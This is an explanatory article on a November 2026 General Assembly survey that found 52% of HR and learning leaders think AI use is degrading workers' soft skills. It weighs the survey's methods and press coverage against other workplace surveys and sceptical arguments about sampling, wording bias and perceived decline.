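# The November 2026 survey of HR leaders on AI use and workers' soft skills

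## What the survey asked and what it found

Office workers can now use AI to reply to an awkward message or work out how to calm an angry customer. In November 2026, the training company General Assembly reported the results of a survey of 510 leaders in human resources (HR) and in learning and development (L&D), which handles staff training, at large firms. Of these leaders, 52% said that AI use is degrading soft skills, the abilities people use in dealing with others at work, such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration.

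Some people take that number as a sign of a real loss, others see it as only a record of HR leaders' opinions, and still others think AI can make workers better at these same skills.

### Who ran the survey and who took part

General Assembly (2026) describes itself as an education company founded in 2011 that teaches technology, data and business subjects to individuals and employers. It belongs to LHH, a career-services business within the staffing company Adecco Group. In *Tech "Talent Wars" Are Over as More Companies Prioritize Upskilling* (2026), a release about an earlier survey of technology recruiters, it calls itself an "AI training provider". It sells large companies an AI Academy, which combines basic AI education with courses for leaders and for particular roles. The HR leaders it surveyed are the kind of people who buy this training.

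Two trade publications covered the results. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026), published on 19 November by the technology site IT Brief New Zealand, gives the fuller account. *L&D leaders shift focus to skills erosion amid AI adoption* (Tilo, 2026) appeared a day later in the magazine Human Resources Director. Both articles rely on General Assembly's figures and a statement from its chief executive, Daniele Grassi.

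Lagonsin gives the number of respondents and says that they work at large companies in six countries. Neither press report names the countries, defines "large", gives the dates of the fieldwork, identifies a polling firm or includes the questions. General Assembly has given more detail about earlier surveys. *Leaders are gaining ground on AI skills* (2025) reports that it surveyed 651 company leaders, in October 2024 and again in September 2025. They were vice-presidents in the US and directors and vice-presidents in the UK. *The State of AI Adoption* (2025) says that General Assembly worked with survey specialists "like Wakefield Research", but this doesn't establish who ran the 2026 survey.

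The wording of the questions is the most important missing detail. If the survey asked leaders to agree or disagree with the statement "AI use is degrading our employees' soft skills", some may have agreed because they tend to agree with any statement they are given. Asking whether AI had improved these skills, worsened them or left them unchanged could easily have produced a different number from the same 510 people.

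The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many respondents were dedicated L&D professionals. Lagonsin reports that 50% of these professionals, 32% of HR leaders with a broader job who also oversee training, and 36% of all respondents count course completions among their main measures of success. If those two groups make up the whole sample and General Assembly did not weight the answers, about 22% of respondents were L&D professionals. Allowing for rounding, the share lies between a sixth and a little over a quarter. Most of the 510 were therefore probably general HR leaders, who may know a lot about complaints, hiring and disputes between colleagues, and less about how anyone performs in a course.

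### The findings on skills

Five of the results relate to soft skills or the pressure to teach AI. The head counts below assume that all 510 people answered every question.

| Share | Approximate number of people | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 265 | AI use is degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration |
| 41% | 209 | Making sure employees keep or develop critical thinking, communication and other soft skills despite using AI is one of their biggest challenges for the coming year |
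| 83% | 423 | Human skills are becoming more valued in their organisation |
| 59% | 301 | Demand for soft skills training will rise |
| 64% | 326 | Their team is under pressure to deliver AI training across the workforce |

"Human skills" is General Assembly's own term for soft skills, and its scope varies slightly between findings. The 52% finding gives communication, conflict resolution and collaboration as examples, all of which require another person. The 41% finding adds critical thinking, which a worker can do alone. Evidence that AI affects how people reason about a document would therefore be relevant to the 41% finding but have little bearing on the 52% finding.

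The 52% and 41% figures also come from different questions. The first was about whether AI use is doing harm now, and the second was about leaders' own workload in the year ahead. Among the other concerns in the same part of the survey, 35% named the difficulty of tying training to business results, 33% named closing the AI skills gap, and 31% named change management and employees' fatigue with AI. Together with the 41%, these shares add up to well over 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. Lagonsin ranks the 35% item second, so the soft skills item probably ranked first.

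A respondent could easily give one answer without the other. An HR director may believe that AI is harming how colleagues write to each other but have three more urgent problems. Another may have seen no damage so far but expect that preventing it will take up much of 2027. If both percentages refer to all 510 respondents, at least 11% (52 minus 41) see degradation and did not list soft skills among their biggest challenges. The share who gave both answers could be as high as 41% or, because 52 and 41 add up to less than 100, as low as zero. Only a cross-tabulation, a count of how each person answered both questions, would show the actual share, and neither press account includes one.

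They also don't break down the other 48%, which could include leaders who think AI improves communication, see no effect or don't know. The breakdown matters because 40% of respondents reporting improvement would mean that HR leaders are divided, while 40% being unsure would suggest that many had not looked into it.

The 83% and 59% figures are about demand. A company may value an ability more because its staff are losing it, or because AI has taken over other work and left dealing with people as a larger part of the job. The 83% figure fits both explanations equally well. While 59% expect more demand for soft skills training, 57% expect more demand for role-specific AI training, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of 510. Grassi likewise says that L&D professionals must teach the AI skills each role needs and also ensure that the most important human skills "don't erode in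 the process". This treats erosion as something to prevent, a milder claim than that of the 52% of respondents who said it is already under way.

### How the claim changed in the press

Lagonsin correctly reports that respondents blamed AI use, but the headline over the article says "AI training" instead. In a company, AI training means courses that teach staff to work with AI tools, and no respondent is on record as saying that such courses damage anyone's communication. The error probably comes from compressing another point in the article, that firms are expanding AI training while they try to preserve skills that are harder to automate. A manager who read only the headline might cut the courses and leave daily AI use unchanged, which the finding doesn't support.

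Tilo's version contains a subtler error. It says that "protecting degrading human skills" is among the top challenges that L&D leaders expect in 2027, and lists communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. The list comes from the question where 52% of respondents said that skills were degrading, and the challenge from the one where 41% called soft skills a major challenge. Tilo gives neither percentage, and combining the two answers makes the degradation look like a fact that everyone is coping with. Tilo also calls the respondents "L&D leaders", although most were probably HR leaders with wider duties.

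The same article opens with a study by RedThread Research, an analyst firm, that is separate from General Assembly's survey. It found L&D leaders "deliberately building" expertise that AI may erode. That finding concerns what L&D leaders are doing, whereas General Assembly's 52% concerns what its respondents believe is happening to their employees.

### What "eroding" can mean

When HR leaders say that a skill is degrading or eroding, they may mean any of three things, and even a careful account of the survey leaves it unclear which. A single worker's case can illustrate all three.

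Offloading means handing AI a task that one would otherwise have done oneself. For example, an account manager who wrote her own difficult emails for ten years now has AI write all of them, including refusals, reminders about unpaid invoices, and apologies to clients whose orders went missing. If the AI system fails one morning and she writes an apology as well as she ever did, only more slowly, then the change is in how often she exercises the ability, which is called reduced use.

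Suppose instead that she can't get the tone right that morning. She writes a stiff draft that blames the courier, and the client ends up angrier than before. This is skill loss, because she would have managed it two years earlier.

She might instead have joined the firm straight from university last spring and had AI write her difficult emails since the first week. Her unaided apology would be just as bad, but this would be missed learning rather than a lost skill, because she never had the practice that would have taught her.

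*Who's Flying the Plane?* (Schooling, 2026) uses aviation to explain the difference between losing a skill and never learning it. Nearly thirty years ago, Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, worried that pilots were giving up the ability to fly. The phrase "children of the magenta line" refers to pilots who follow the coloured course line on the cockpit display and rely on the automation behind it. Schooling, who writes about HR, thinks employers should worry about employees who never learn to "hand-fly", because they have no skill to recover, unlike an experienced pilot who has grown rusty.

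Each situation would need different evidence. To show skill loss, a researcher has to measure the same people before and after they come to rely on AI. To show missed learning, a researcher has to compare newcomers who start work with AI to similar newcomers who start without it. Tracking only one group of newcomers could mislead, because they might improve every month and still end up far behind where ordinary practice would have taken them. To show reduced use, it is enough to count who writes what. The remedies also differ, and the ten-year veteran whose skill is intact does not need a course in writing difficult emails.

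The survey results, as the press reported them, do not separate these cases. "Degrading" sounds most like skill loss, but a leader thinking of the new graduates could sincerely choose it. The phrase "retain or develop" in the 41% item combines keeping an old skill with acquiring a new one.

### Why good work done with AI settles little

In all three versions of the story, the client receives the same email, which is courteous, clear and prompt because AI wrote it. A manager who judges the account manager by her correspondence cannot tell whether she still has the ability, has lost it or never had it. To find out, the manager would need an unaided test, which measures what a person can do without AI.

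Some workers see this gap in themselves. *TalentLMS warns AI is widening workplace learning debt* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on a survey by TalentLMS, which sells a staff training platform. Half of the employees said AI lets them finish work without understanding the underlying process, 37% said AI tools have made them appear more competent at work than they are, and 29% said they had delivered work without being able to fully explain how they did it. TalentLMS (2026) inferred in the title of its release that "AI Use May Be Masking Skill Gaps". These answers give a reason to distrust finished work as a measure of the person who handed it in, but they are self-reported and concern work in general, so they cannot show how many people would fail to write a decent apology.

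HR leaders can also mistake reduced use of a skill for loss of it. If half the messages in an office now have the same smooth, faintly impersonal style, that is good evidence that workers are offloading their writing to AI, but it doesn't show that they can no longer write. Some of the 52% may have made this mistake. Others may have watched people struggle in meetings, where AI couldn't help them, which would be much closer to an unaided test.

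Such a test of soft skills is awkward to build but possible. The account manager could write her apology without access to AI. She could also spend ten minutes with an actor playing the angry client, while assessors who do not know how much she uses AI score the conversation. The two results might differ, since someone who has AI write all her difficult emails may still have difficult conversations every day.

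One could object that none of this matters if AI is always available. Schooling concedes this about telephone numbers: people stopped memorising them once their phones stored them, and the loss is mostly harmless because the contacts app rarely fails. Losing the ability to write difficult emails may be similarly harmless. Conflict resolution seems harder to hand over to AI, because an angry colleague in the room expects an answer before anyone has time to type a prompt.

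## The case that AI use is weakening soft skills

People who think AI use is weakening soft skills worry most about situations like facing an angry colleague who wants an answer on the spot. They accept that AI can't take over that conversation, but they fear that someone who has let AI handle every easier exchange will come to it out of practice.

The argument is that people keep up their soft skills by using them, much as they keep up a foreign language by speaking it, and that AI takes away many of their occasions to do so. On this view, experienced workers get worse at dealing with people, and newcomers never get good at it.

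Jonathan Tabah, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a general version of this argument at an HR conference in Sydney in November 2026. He said that some skills "will naturally decline as work changes" and, like Schooling, compared employees to pilots, according to Human Resources Director's *How can HR address skills atrophy?* (2026). The consultancy HFS Research argues that judgement "weakens when it is no longer required". Amit Das, head of HR at the Indian publisher Bennett Coleman, is more worried about learning. In Mortgage Professional's *Is AI eroding critical thinking in the workplace?* (2026), he warns of "the quiet erosion of the experiences through which people learn to think".

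Few people would dispute the first step. Examples of AI doing a task aren't enough to establish the second, because a worker who saves an hour on emails may spend it talking to colleagues and get more practice in conversation than before. The third depends on how much practice a skill needs. Someone who has handled difficult clients for ten years may need very little to stay good at it.

### When AI drafts the message

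An employee writing a refusal to a client has to guess what the client already knows and how they will react, choose which reason to give, and decide how blunt to be. The client's reply then shows whether the guess was right. Solutions Review, a technology site, notes that AI can soften a difficult point or suggest wording when an employee feels stuck. On the lost-practice view, employees build the skill by working through those moments themselves.

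A worker who reads the AI draft critically and rewrites half of it still makes many of these decisions, but a lot of workers don't read that closely. *The Pulse of Work in 2026* (2026) is a global survey of 2,500 employees and IT leaders by GoTo, which sells communications and IT software, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In it, 69% of employees said they don't always double-check what AI produces for low-stakes tasks such as writing emails. Someone who sends an AI-written apology without reading it properly gets no practice in making these decisions, and a friendly reply teaches them only that AI can write an apology.

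The language-learning company Preply has the most detailed figures on AI and workplace writing. *AI writing use linked to weaker live chat confidence* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that Preply and its partner Dataframe surveyed 1,142 people in the US in May 2026. Of the 1,002 who had jobs, 33% said they use AI to write work communications several times a day.

That is probably well above the share in the whole workforce. Gallup found that only 15% of US workers use AI daily for any purpose, and 52% use it in their jobs at all. Preply seems to have reached unusually many heavy users, so its figures are a poor guide to how common any of this is. They are more useful for comparing heavy users with other workers.

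People often ask a colleague whether a delicate email sounds too harsh before they send it, and drafting with AI can remove that conversation too. Tech.co's *Managers, Move Aside. Agentic AI Is Here to Help* reports the results of an Adobe survey of more than 1,000 full-time employees who use AI every week. For drafting difficult or high-stakes messages, 54% preferred agentic AI (AI that can carry out tasks with some independence), while 23% turned to managers or peers.

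All this makes a decent case that heavy AI users get less practice at writing to people. The case that they get less practice at resolving conflict is weaker, because much of that happens face to face.

### When AI stands in for a difficult conversation

Leena Rinne, a vice-president at the training company Skillsoft, uses the term "socially offloading", usually called social offloading, for handing AI interpersonal work that needs human judgement, empathy or courage. She models it on "cognitive offloading", which means using technology to save mental effort. Munis (2026) explained the idea in *It’s just his AI and my AI going back and forth*, published in Fortune magazine in March.

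The headline comes from a story an employee told Rinne. Her boss had sent her a message she couldn't quite follow, and she suspected that AI had written it. She asked an AI tool what it meant. When the tool explained the message and offered to draft a reply, she realised that her boss's AI was in effect talking to hers. She told Rinne that she couldn't work out how to get on with her boss, because they were hardly dealing with each other.

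Rinne argues that even if AI gives good advice on every message, the employee doesn't learn the skill: "I don't actually learn how to engage with my boss." When the boss then asks something face to face, the employee has little experience to draw on.

Munis gives two further examples, which remove different amounts of practice. An employee who has AI answer a stressful email from a manager may skip the exchange almost entirely. A manager who asks AI how to approach a performance review still has to conduct it. The advice could even make the manager better at reviews, if it is good and the manager remembers it. Counting both as social offloading overstates the harm from lost practice.

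Rinne makes a similar distinction, objecting to AI that supplies the words but approving of AI that gives practice. Skillsoft sells an AI product called CAISY that lets people rehearse a conversation and get feedback before they have the real one. This gives her a commercial reason to make the distinction, but it follows from the argument regardless of who makes it.

Several surveys suggest that AI often stands in for people in this way. In Preply's survey, 63% of employed respondents said they use AI to avoid difficult conversations at work. Gallup found that only 52% of US workers use AI at work at all, so Preply's figure can't hold for US workers in general. The wording also makes it unclear what respondents did. Some may have sent a careful AI-written message when they should have talked to someone, though people used email the same way long before AI. Others may have used AI to settle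 a misunderstanding before it became an argument.

GoTo reports that 37% of employees in 2026 said they had used AI for work requiring emotional intelligence, up from 29% in 2025. The share who had used it for ethical or sensitive personnel actions rose from 16% to 28%. GoTo counts both uses as misuse, but many of these employees may only have wanted advice.

Avoidance could also reinforce itself, because someone who dodges one hard conversation is less ready for the next and so has more reason to dodge that one too. VKTR, a site about AI at work, describes research in which the people most likely to withdraw from difficult conversations were also those whose communication had become most mediated. This cycle would produce that pattern, but the pattern would also appear if people who have always hated confrontation were the most eager to communicate through AI.

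### When AI answers a newcomer's question

Suppose a new graduate wants to know how to chase a client who pays late. A few years ago she would have asked an experienced colleague at the next desk. She would have practised interrupting a busy person politely and seen a little of how that colleague thinks about clients. AI gives her the answer at once, and she doesn't have to admit to anyone that she didn't know.

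AI lets workers get help without admitting to a colleague that they don't know something, which matters because many avoid admitting it. Mitchell reports that 47% of employees in the TalentLMS survey had kept quiet about not knowing how to do something in their job, and about half of those said they didn't want to look incompetent. Adobe found that workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent a question they would hesitate to ask leadership. For easy questions, 68% went to AI and 4% to their manager.

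The largest survey on this point comes from MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. It polled more than 22,000 employees in ten regions in June and July. *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, in FM magazine, reports that 74% of regular AI users now ask a chatbot questions they would once have put to a colleague. Among all respondents, 59% said they seek second opinions from colleagues less often, and 46% said they know less about how their colleagues think and approach problems. Thirty-eight percent said newer workers have fewer natural opportunities to build relationships, because many routine interactions no longer happen.

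MyIQ cautions that its findings don't establish that AI use directly weakens relationships at work. The 38% figure is weaker evidence than the others because it includes people's judgments of their colleagues' opportunities, and having fewer opportunities doesn't necessarily make someone worse at talking to people.

When junior staff ask fewer questions, senior staff also lose practice at explaining things to beginners, which is a communication skill. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that its engineers were first asking Claude the questions they used to ask each other, and some reported fewer chances for mentorship and collaboration. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often."

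Handing work to a colleague takes skill too, since someone has to explain the task, check the result and say what is wrong with it. *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, at 7.1% of respondents. The random sampling should make this survey more representative than most of the others here, and the change it found is modest.

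The Adaptavist Group surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in the UK, US, Canada and Germany. According to Print in the Channel's *1 in 3 Workers refer to AI more than their Colleagues*, 32% said they speak to colleagues less since they started using generative AI. Confirming that drop would require data on what people did, such as records of meetings and messages.

Even if newcomers are getting less practice, AI may not be the main reason. Rinne blames what she calls a leadership vacuum. Companies have cut middle managers, and with them much of the coaching that young employees used to receive. Munis gives the example of an AI team at Meta with one boss for every 50 engineers, when the usual upper limit is 25. Tessa West, a psychologist at New York University, attributes the problem to young people dating and socialising less than they used to, because early relationships are where people learn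 to negotiate and compromise. If either is right, new graduates will struggle with colleagues even at firms that have never bought an AI tool. These causes could also add to the effect of AI, since a graduate who shares a manager with 49 others has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot.

### Confidence without AI

Preply also asked about situations in which people have to manage without AI, and these answers bear most directly on General Assembly's claim. Among all respondents, 51% said they find unplanned conversation harder because of AI, compared with 66% of Gen Z respondents. In addition, 44% of respondents said they sometimes freeze in face-to-face conversation because they can't review or edit their words first.

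People who use AI for writing every day were more likely than workers overall to report lower confidence without it in five situations. The figures for all workers include the daily users, which makes the difference look smaller. The last column excludes them, assuming they make up 33% of the sample.

| Situation | Daily users | All workers | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing professionally | 37.7% | 31.1% | 28% |
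| Giving critical feedback | 33.7% | 28.0% | 25% |
| Presenting to a group | 28.7% | 21.9% | 19% |
| Speaking in meetings | 26.8% | 20.5% | 17% |
| Networking or socialising at a professional event | 23.5% | 16.6% | 13% |

On that assumption, daily users are eight to eleven percentage points ahead of everyone else in every row. If they make up more than 33% of the sample, the true gaps are wider.

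The pattern doesn't fit the argument from lost practice very well. These people have handed their writing to AI, so their confidence should have suffered most in writing. But the gap for writing is about the same as the gap for networking events, where hardly anyone could have used AI. Perhaps people who lose confidence in their writing come to doubt themselves everywhere. But people who were already unsure of themselves may also be the ones who take up AI most eagerly, and they would give the same answers.

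"Less confident without AI" is also ambiguous. It may mean that someone feels less sure than they did two years ago, which would suggest a decline, or only that they feel less sure than when AI is helping them, which could be true of a worker whose ability hasn't changed.

Daily users were also more likely to say AI had increased their confidence in their communication skills (71%, compared with 53% of workers overall). People who think AI weakens soft skills can explain this by saying that AI makes workers confident about the message they are about to send, but they lose that confidence when they have to speak. Preply concluded that workers need to keep practising live communication, advice that serves its commercial interest as a language-learning company.

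GoTo's survey asked about social skills more directly, and 31% of employees, including 37% of Gen Z employees, said AI had worsened their social skills at work. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking workers what General Assembly asked HR leaders, and the figure is much lower than General Assembly's 52%. GoTo's figure also has the advantage of coming from people describing themselves. However, in GoTo's section on the benefits of AI, 69% of employees named more collaboration with coworkers. Workers could be collaborating more often but less well, though a large loss of contact would be hard to reconcile with that answer.

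### Surveys that are mainly about thinking

Reports on skill erosion often put IBM's 60% figure next to claims about communication. The figure comes from a survey of 8,800 full-time employees in 28 countries, which IBM's research arm ran with the forecasting firm Oxford Economics from April to June 2026. IBM sells AI systems and advice on how to use them.

Reports differ considerably on what the 60% said. According to IBM (2026), the company's own announcement, they "worry" that AI is eroding their skills. According to THE Journal's *Study* (2026), they say that skill erosion directly affects them. Mortgage Professional reports that they say AI is eroding their skills, and Human Resources Director reports that they believe it is.

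A second figure in IBM's announcement helps to show which version is right. Of the employees who worry about erosion, three in four said that AI has already begun to erode at least some of their skills. If all of the 60% had reported actual erosion, that share would have been close to 100%. Three-quarters of 60% is 45%, or roughly 4,000 people, which is a better estimate of how many employees think some of their skills have already eroded. The total could be slightly higher if a few employees who don't worry also think so.

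IBM's respondents cited critical thinking most often as a declining skill. This supports the worry in General Assembly's 41% item but gives little support to the 52% claim about dealing with people. Similarly, 46% of the 1,500 heads of HR in a separate IBM survey named skill erosion among their top concerns.

GoTo's best-known figure has the same limitation. In its survey, 39% of employees, and 46% of Gen Z, said AI is eroding their skills and making them less intelligent. That statement combines two claims, so someone who feels out of practice at writing reports but no less intelligent has no good way to answer. GoTo also describes the cause inconsistently. A chart in its report attributes the effect to AI, but the press release, *Half of Employees Say They Rely Too Much on AI*, attributes it to "overreliance", which implies that moderate use could be harmless.

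TalentLMS looked at what it calls learning debt, the backlog that builds up when jobs change faster than companies train people. It found that some employees finish work without understanding the process behind it, and that 59% use AI at least sometimes for tasks they were never trained to do. The 29% who had delivered work they couldn't fully explain have trouble communicating it because they don't understand it, so a course in presenting wouldn't help them.

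The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, asked 70 senior executives around the world and found that half already observe de-skilling in their organisations. Its concern is again with thinking, especially judgement and originality, but its point about scale would apply to soft skills too. An organisation can cope when one employee loses an ability, because others still have it, but it has a much bigger problem when hundreds lose it at once. If a whole department forgot how to calm an angry client, the next graduate to join would have nobody to learn from.

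The main survey support for the claim that AI use is weakening soft skills comes from answers to the Preply and MyIQ surveys and GoTo's item on social skills. All three rely on what people say about themselves and their colleagues, so they have the usual weaknesses of such answers.

### What the position predicts

The argument commits its holders to several predictions that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

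If AI is taking away practice, contact between colleagues should fall, or become easier and more routine, after a firm introduces AI. Logs of meetings and messages could show a fall in contact, but they would be less useful for showing that people had stopped having difficult conversations, which may be rare and may matter most. A firm where people still talk as much as before, about equally hard things, would be a counterexample to the second step.

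Heavy users should also do worse on a test without AI than they did before they relied on it, and their scores should fall further than those of similar colleagues who use it little. The comparison with colleagues is necessary because everyone's scores might drop for another reason, such as a move to working from home.

If AI use is weakening soft skills, graduates who start work with AI should fall further behind other graduates over time. In their first month, when neither group has had much practice, both might handle an upset client about equally well. After two years, the graduates who use AI should be clearly worse at it. To separate the effect of AI from that of Rinne's leadership vacuum, a researcher would need to compare firms where managers look after similar numbers of people but staff use AI to different degrees.

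If AI use weakens soft skills by reducing practice, how people use AI should matter more than how often they use it. Suppose two managers each spend an hour a week asking AI about difficult conversations. One sends the messages that AI writes and avoids the meetings, while the other rehearses with AI and then has the meetings. Only the first manager's skills should decline over time. If both managers declined equally, lost practice would not explain the decline.

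Finally, the damage should be partly reversible. An experienced account manager who goes back to writing her own apologies should regain the skill within weeks or months because she once had it, while a graduate who never learned should need about as long as any other beginner.

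## The case that the survey shows opinion and not a loss of skill

General Assembly's survey can't test any of those predictions, because it recorded what HR and learning leaders believe, not how well anyone communicates. Sceptics only have to show that about half of these leaders could have blamed AI whether or not skills were getting worse. They don't have to claim that workers' soft skills are fine.

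### Whether most HR leaders hold this view

About 265 of the 510 respondents said AI use is degrading soft skills. Suppose General Assembly had picked the 510 at random from all such leaders at large firms. A second random sample would have produced a slightly different percentage, and the margin of error is the range within which such results usually fall. The standard 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 510) ≈ 0.043

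Here 0.52 and 0.48 are the shares who did and didn't give the answer, and the factor 1.96 makes the range wide enough to cover the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. The margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the true share could be roughly 48% to 56%. So even a perfect random sample would not show that a majority of such leaders hold the view.

This matters only for the claim that a majority of HR leaders at large firms see AI harming their employees. If the share is 48%, many of them are still worried.

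A bigger problem is that the 510 respondents probably weren't a random sample. Neither press account explains how General Assembly found them, but market researchers often find business respondents through online panels, whose members volunteer in return for payment. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that giving a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". The formula for that margin assumes that respondents were chosen at random. When people volunteer instead, the error may be much larger than 4.3 points, by an amount the formula can't estimate.

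Some panel members also lie about who they are. Bell and Gift (2023), in *Fraud in Online Surveys*, hired a well-known market research firm to survey a specialised group, then screened the respondents rigorously. Over 81% seemed to have misrepresented their credentials to get into the survey and be paid. NORC's review of the research, *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), concludes that verifying who is answering online surveys has become increasingly difficult.

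Anyone can claim to be an HR leader at a large company, though few people are. If 51 of the 510 respondents were impostors, and all of them said AI was degrading skills, then only 214 of the 459 real leaders (47%) said so.

There is no evidence that respondents misrepresented their jobs. General Assembly has worked with established survey firms before, and some of the answers look like they came from people who know the work. For example, dedicated L&D professionals and general HR leaders answered differently about course completions, which would be unlikely if most respondents were impostors.

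### How the wording could raise the number

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to answer "agree", "yes" or "true" regardless of the statement. The polling company YouGov notes that it is thought to be a particular problem when people know little about a subject or have no firm opinion. This may apply to an HR leader who has never tested anyone's ability to resolve a conflict but has to agree or disagree that AI is degrading it.

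In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) measured the effect by randomly giving each person either a claim or its opposite. For example, some had to say whether Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others whether he did not endorse Trump. If people answered only according to their beliefs, the share accepting a claim would equal the share rejecting its opposite. The average gap between these shares was about 12 percentage points on a low-quality survey platform and about 5 on a better panel.

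On the low-quality platform, the gap was widest among people who said they had a postgraduate degree, even though earlier research had found that educated people are the least prone to agreement bias. The pattern disappeared on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues concluded that it came from inattentive respondents and from people who had invented their degrees. The same problem could affect any survey that recruits people with an impressive job title, since those who lie about their title may also be the ones who agree with everything.

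If General Assembly used an agree-or-disagree question, a 5-point gap would mean that 52% accepted the statement but only 47% would have rejected its opposite. With a 12-point gap, only 40% would have rejected it. Both gaps come from questions about political news, so they are only a rough guide to how much wording could matter in a survey about work. Cruz and colleagues recommend the safer method of showing respondents both statements and asking which is more likely to be true.

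However, the wording may have been good. Agreement bias also does little to explain why soft skills probably topped the leaders' list of challenges for the coming year, since someone eager to agree could have ticked any item on it.

### Other reasons skills might look worse

A leader who says AI use is degrading soft skills is judging both that the skills have declined and that AI is the cause. The leader could be right that employees communicate worse than they used to and still be guessing about why.

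An HR leader who sees a young worker freeze when a client shouts at her can't tell from watching whether the pandemic, remote work, AI or simply her age is to blame. A 22-year-old who joined a company in the summer of 2026 was 15 or 16 when schools closed in the spring of 2020, so she may have spent part of her teens in video lessons. Her team may come into the office only two days a week, and she has probably used AI since she started university.

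Other observers of young workers blame other causes. A respondent quoted in Hemsley Fraser's *2026 L&D Impact Survey* (2026) said that young people find social interaction difficult and do "so much on their phones and computers". Leena Rinne of Skillsoft points to the loss of middle managers, and the psychologist Tessa West to a decline in dating and socialising. Any of these explanations could be right, but a question that mentions only AI gives respondents no chance to choose them.

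Changes in hiring can also make a workforce worse at communicating even if no worker's skills decline. In *The State of AI Adoption*, General Assembly reported that 99% of HR professionals at companies using AI had seen more requests to require AI skills for jobs that don't focus on AI. If a company starts favoring AI skills over people skills when it hires, its new staff may be weaker communicators from their first day.

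AI might also affect soft skills by changing how employers divide up work. The learning-software company D2L and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 546 people who make HR and hiring decisions. According to HR Tech Edge's *D2L Report Warns AI Could Erode Entry-Level Workforce Development*, 56% said generative AI was already reducing the number of basic tasks their organisations give to junior staff, and 30% said their organisations were moving towards hiring fewer beginners and relying on mid-level workers who use AI. A junior employee at such a firm might get too little practice at dealing with people even if she never uses AI herself. Telling her to write her own emails wouldn't help much, because she would be missing practice from work that someone else now does.

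The best reply is that AI can do harm alongside these other causes, and that timing sometimes helps tell them apart. Suppose a 45-year-old manager gave good feedback throughout the pandemic and the move to remote work, then became clumsy at it a year after she started having AI write it for her. AI is much more likely to be the cause in her case than in the 22-year-old's. Some of the 265 may have had employees like her in mind, but the published results don't show how many.

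### Who benefits from the finding

General Assembly sells training, and it believed that soft skills were declining before it ran the 2026 survey. In *The State of AI Adoption*, it had already stated that an "overemphasis on technology has resulted in a decline in much-needed soft skills". It gave no figures for that decline, only the soft skills that hiring managers ranked highest, and it ended with a list of AI courses for sale. General Assembly's *The culture gap is real* (2026) says that the hardest skills to find are human ones, such as communication and teamwork, and then promotes the company's AI Academy and team training.

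General Assembly could benefit from publicising harm from AI, even though it sells AI courses. In his statement about the November survey, its chief executive, Daniele Grassi, said that companies increasingly want to combine AI training with soft skills training, and harm from AI is a good reason to buy the two together. The survey also found that organisations were more likely to cut back on ready-made courses from outside providers than on any other kind of training, though only 15% expected to do so. That finding also suits General Assembly, which advertises tailored programmes.

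The respondents have an interest in how the survey's questions are answered. A training department can ask for more money if employees are losing skills. It may also have to defend its existence, because AI can now do some of its work. Tilo describes a global head of learning who found that leaders across her company were already using AI to build their own courses. Dani Johnson, co-founder of RedThread Research, said training departments would have a problem if their value were "the stuff AI can copy now", though she doesn't think it is. People in this position have a reason to stress the skills that AI seems least able to teach.

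The respondents may also find it hard to judge soft skills. Lagonsin reports that 26% of them said it was a major challenge to tell whether people who had completed AI courses were actually competent. It should be easier to check whether someone has learned to use an AI tool than whether she has become worse at calming an angry colleague.

The finding could still be true. A company that earns its money from skill problems has good reason to look for them, and it may find real ones. Respondents also don't seem to have been willing to say anything for a bigger budget. While 83% said human skills are becoming more valued, only 52% said AI is degrading them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% of respondents said these skills are becoming more valued but didn't say AI is degrading them.

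### The same complaint a year earlier

In September 2025, General Assembly reported that 53% of company leaders thought entry-level employees were less prepared for their jobs than those of five years earlier, while only 15% thought they were more prepared. Fifty-six percent blamed entry-level employees' lack of preparation on weak soft skills, up from 50% in 2024. Gaps in soft skills seemed largest at employers with more than 1,000 staff, the size closest to the firms in the 2026 survey, where the figure was 64%.

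The 2025 announcement suggested that weak soft skills could explain why 83% of working adults thought AI could probably do most entry-level jobs as well as people. It didn't blame AI for those weak skills, but HR leaders did in 2026. A sceptic would say that leaders had the same complaint in both years and found a new explanation for it.

The two surveys aren't closely comparable, and the similarity between 53% and 52% is a coincidence. Vice-presidents and directors judged how well beginners were prepared in 2025, while HR and learning leaders judged what AI was doing to employees in general in 2026. ChatGPT had also been available for almost three years by September 2025, so AI could already have contributed to the problem.

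Another result in the 2025 survey helps the sceptics more. The share of leaders who considered entry-level employees very or completely prepared rose from 12% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, while AI was spreading through offices. Yet most leaders still said that beginners had got worse over five years. Both answers could be correct if beginners' preparedness fell steeply before 2024 and then partly recovered. However, psychologists have found a similar mismatch in much larger surveys, and they think the decline in those cases is an illusion.

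### Why people see decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions that had asked more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people were becoming less moral. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had declined, and respondents were about as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end.

They then looked at 107 questions about the present, which about 4.5 million Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. These included whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before, and whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. The answers hardly changed over those years, though they should have got worse if morality had been falling for decades. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation.

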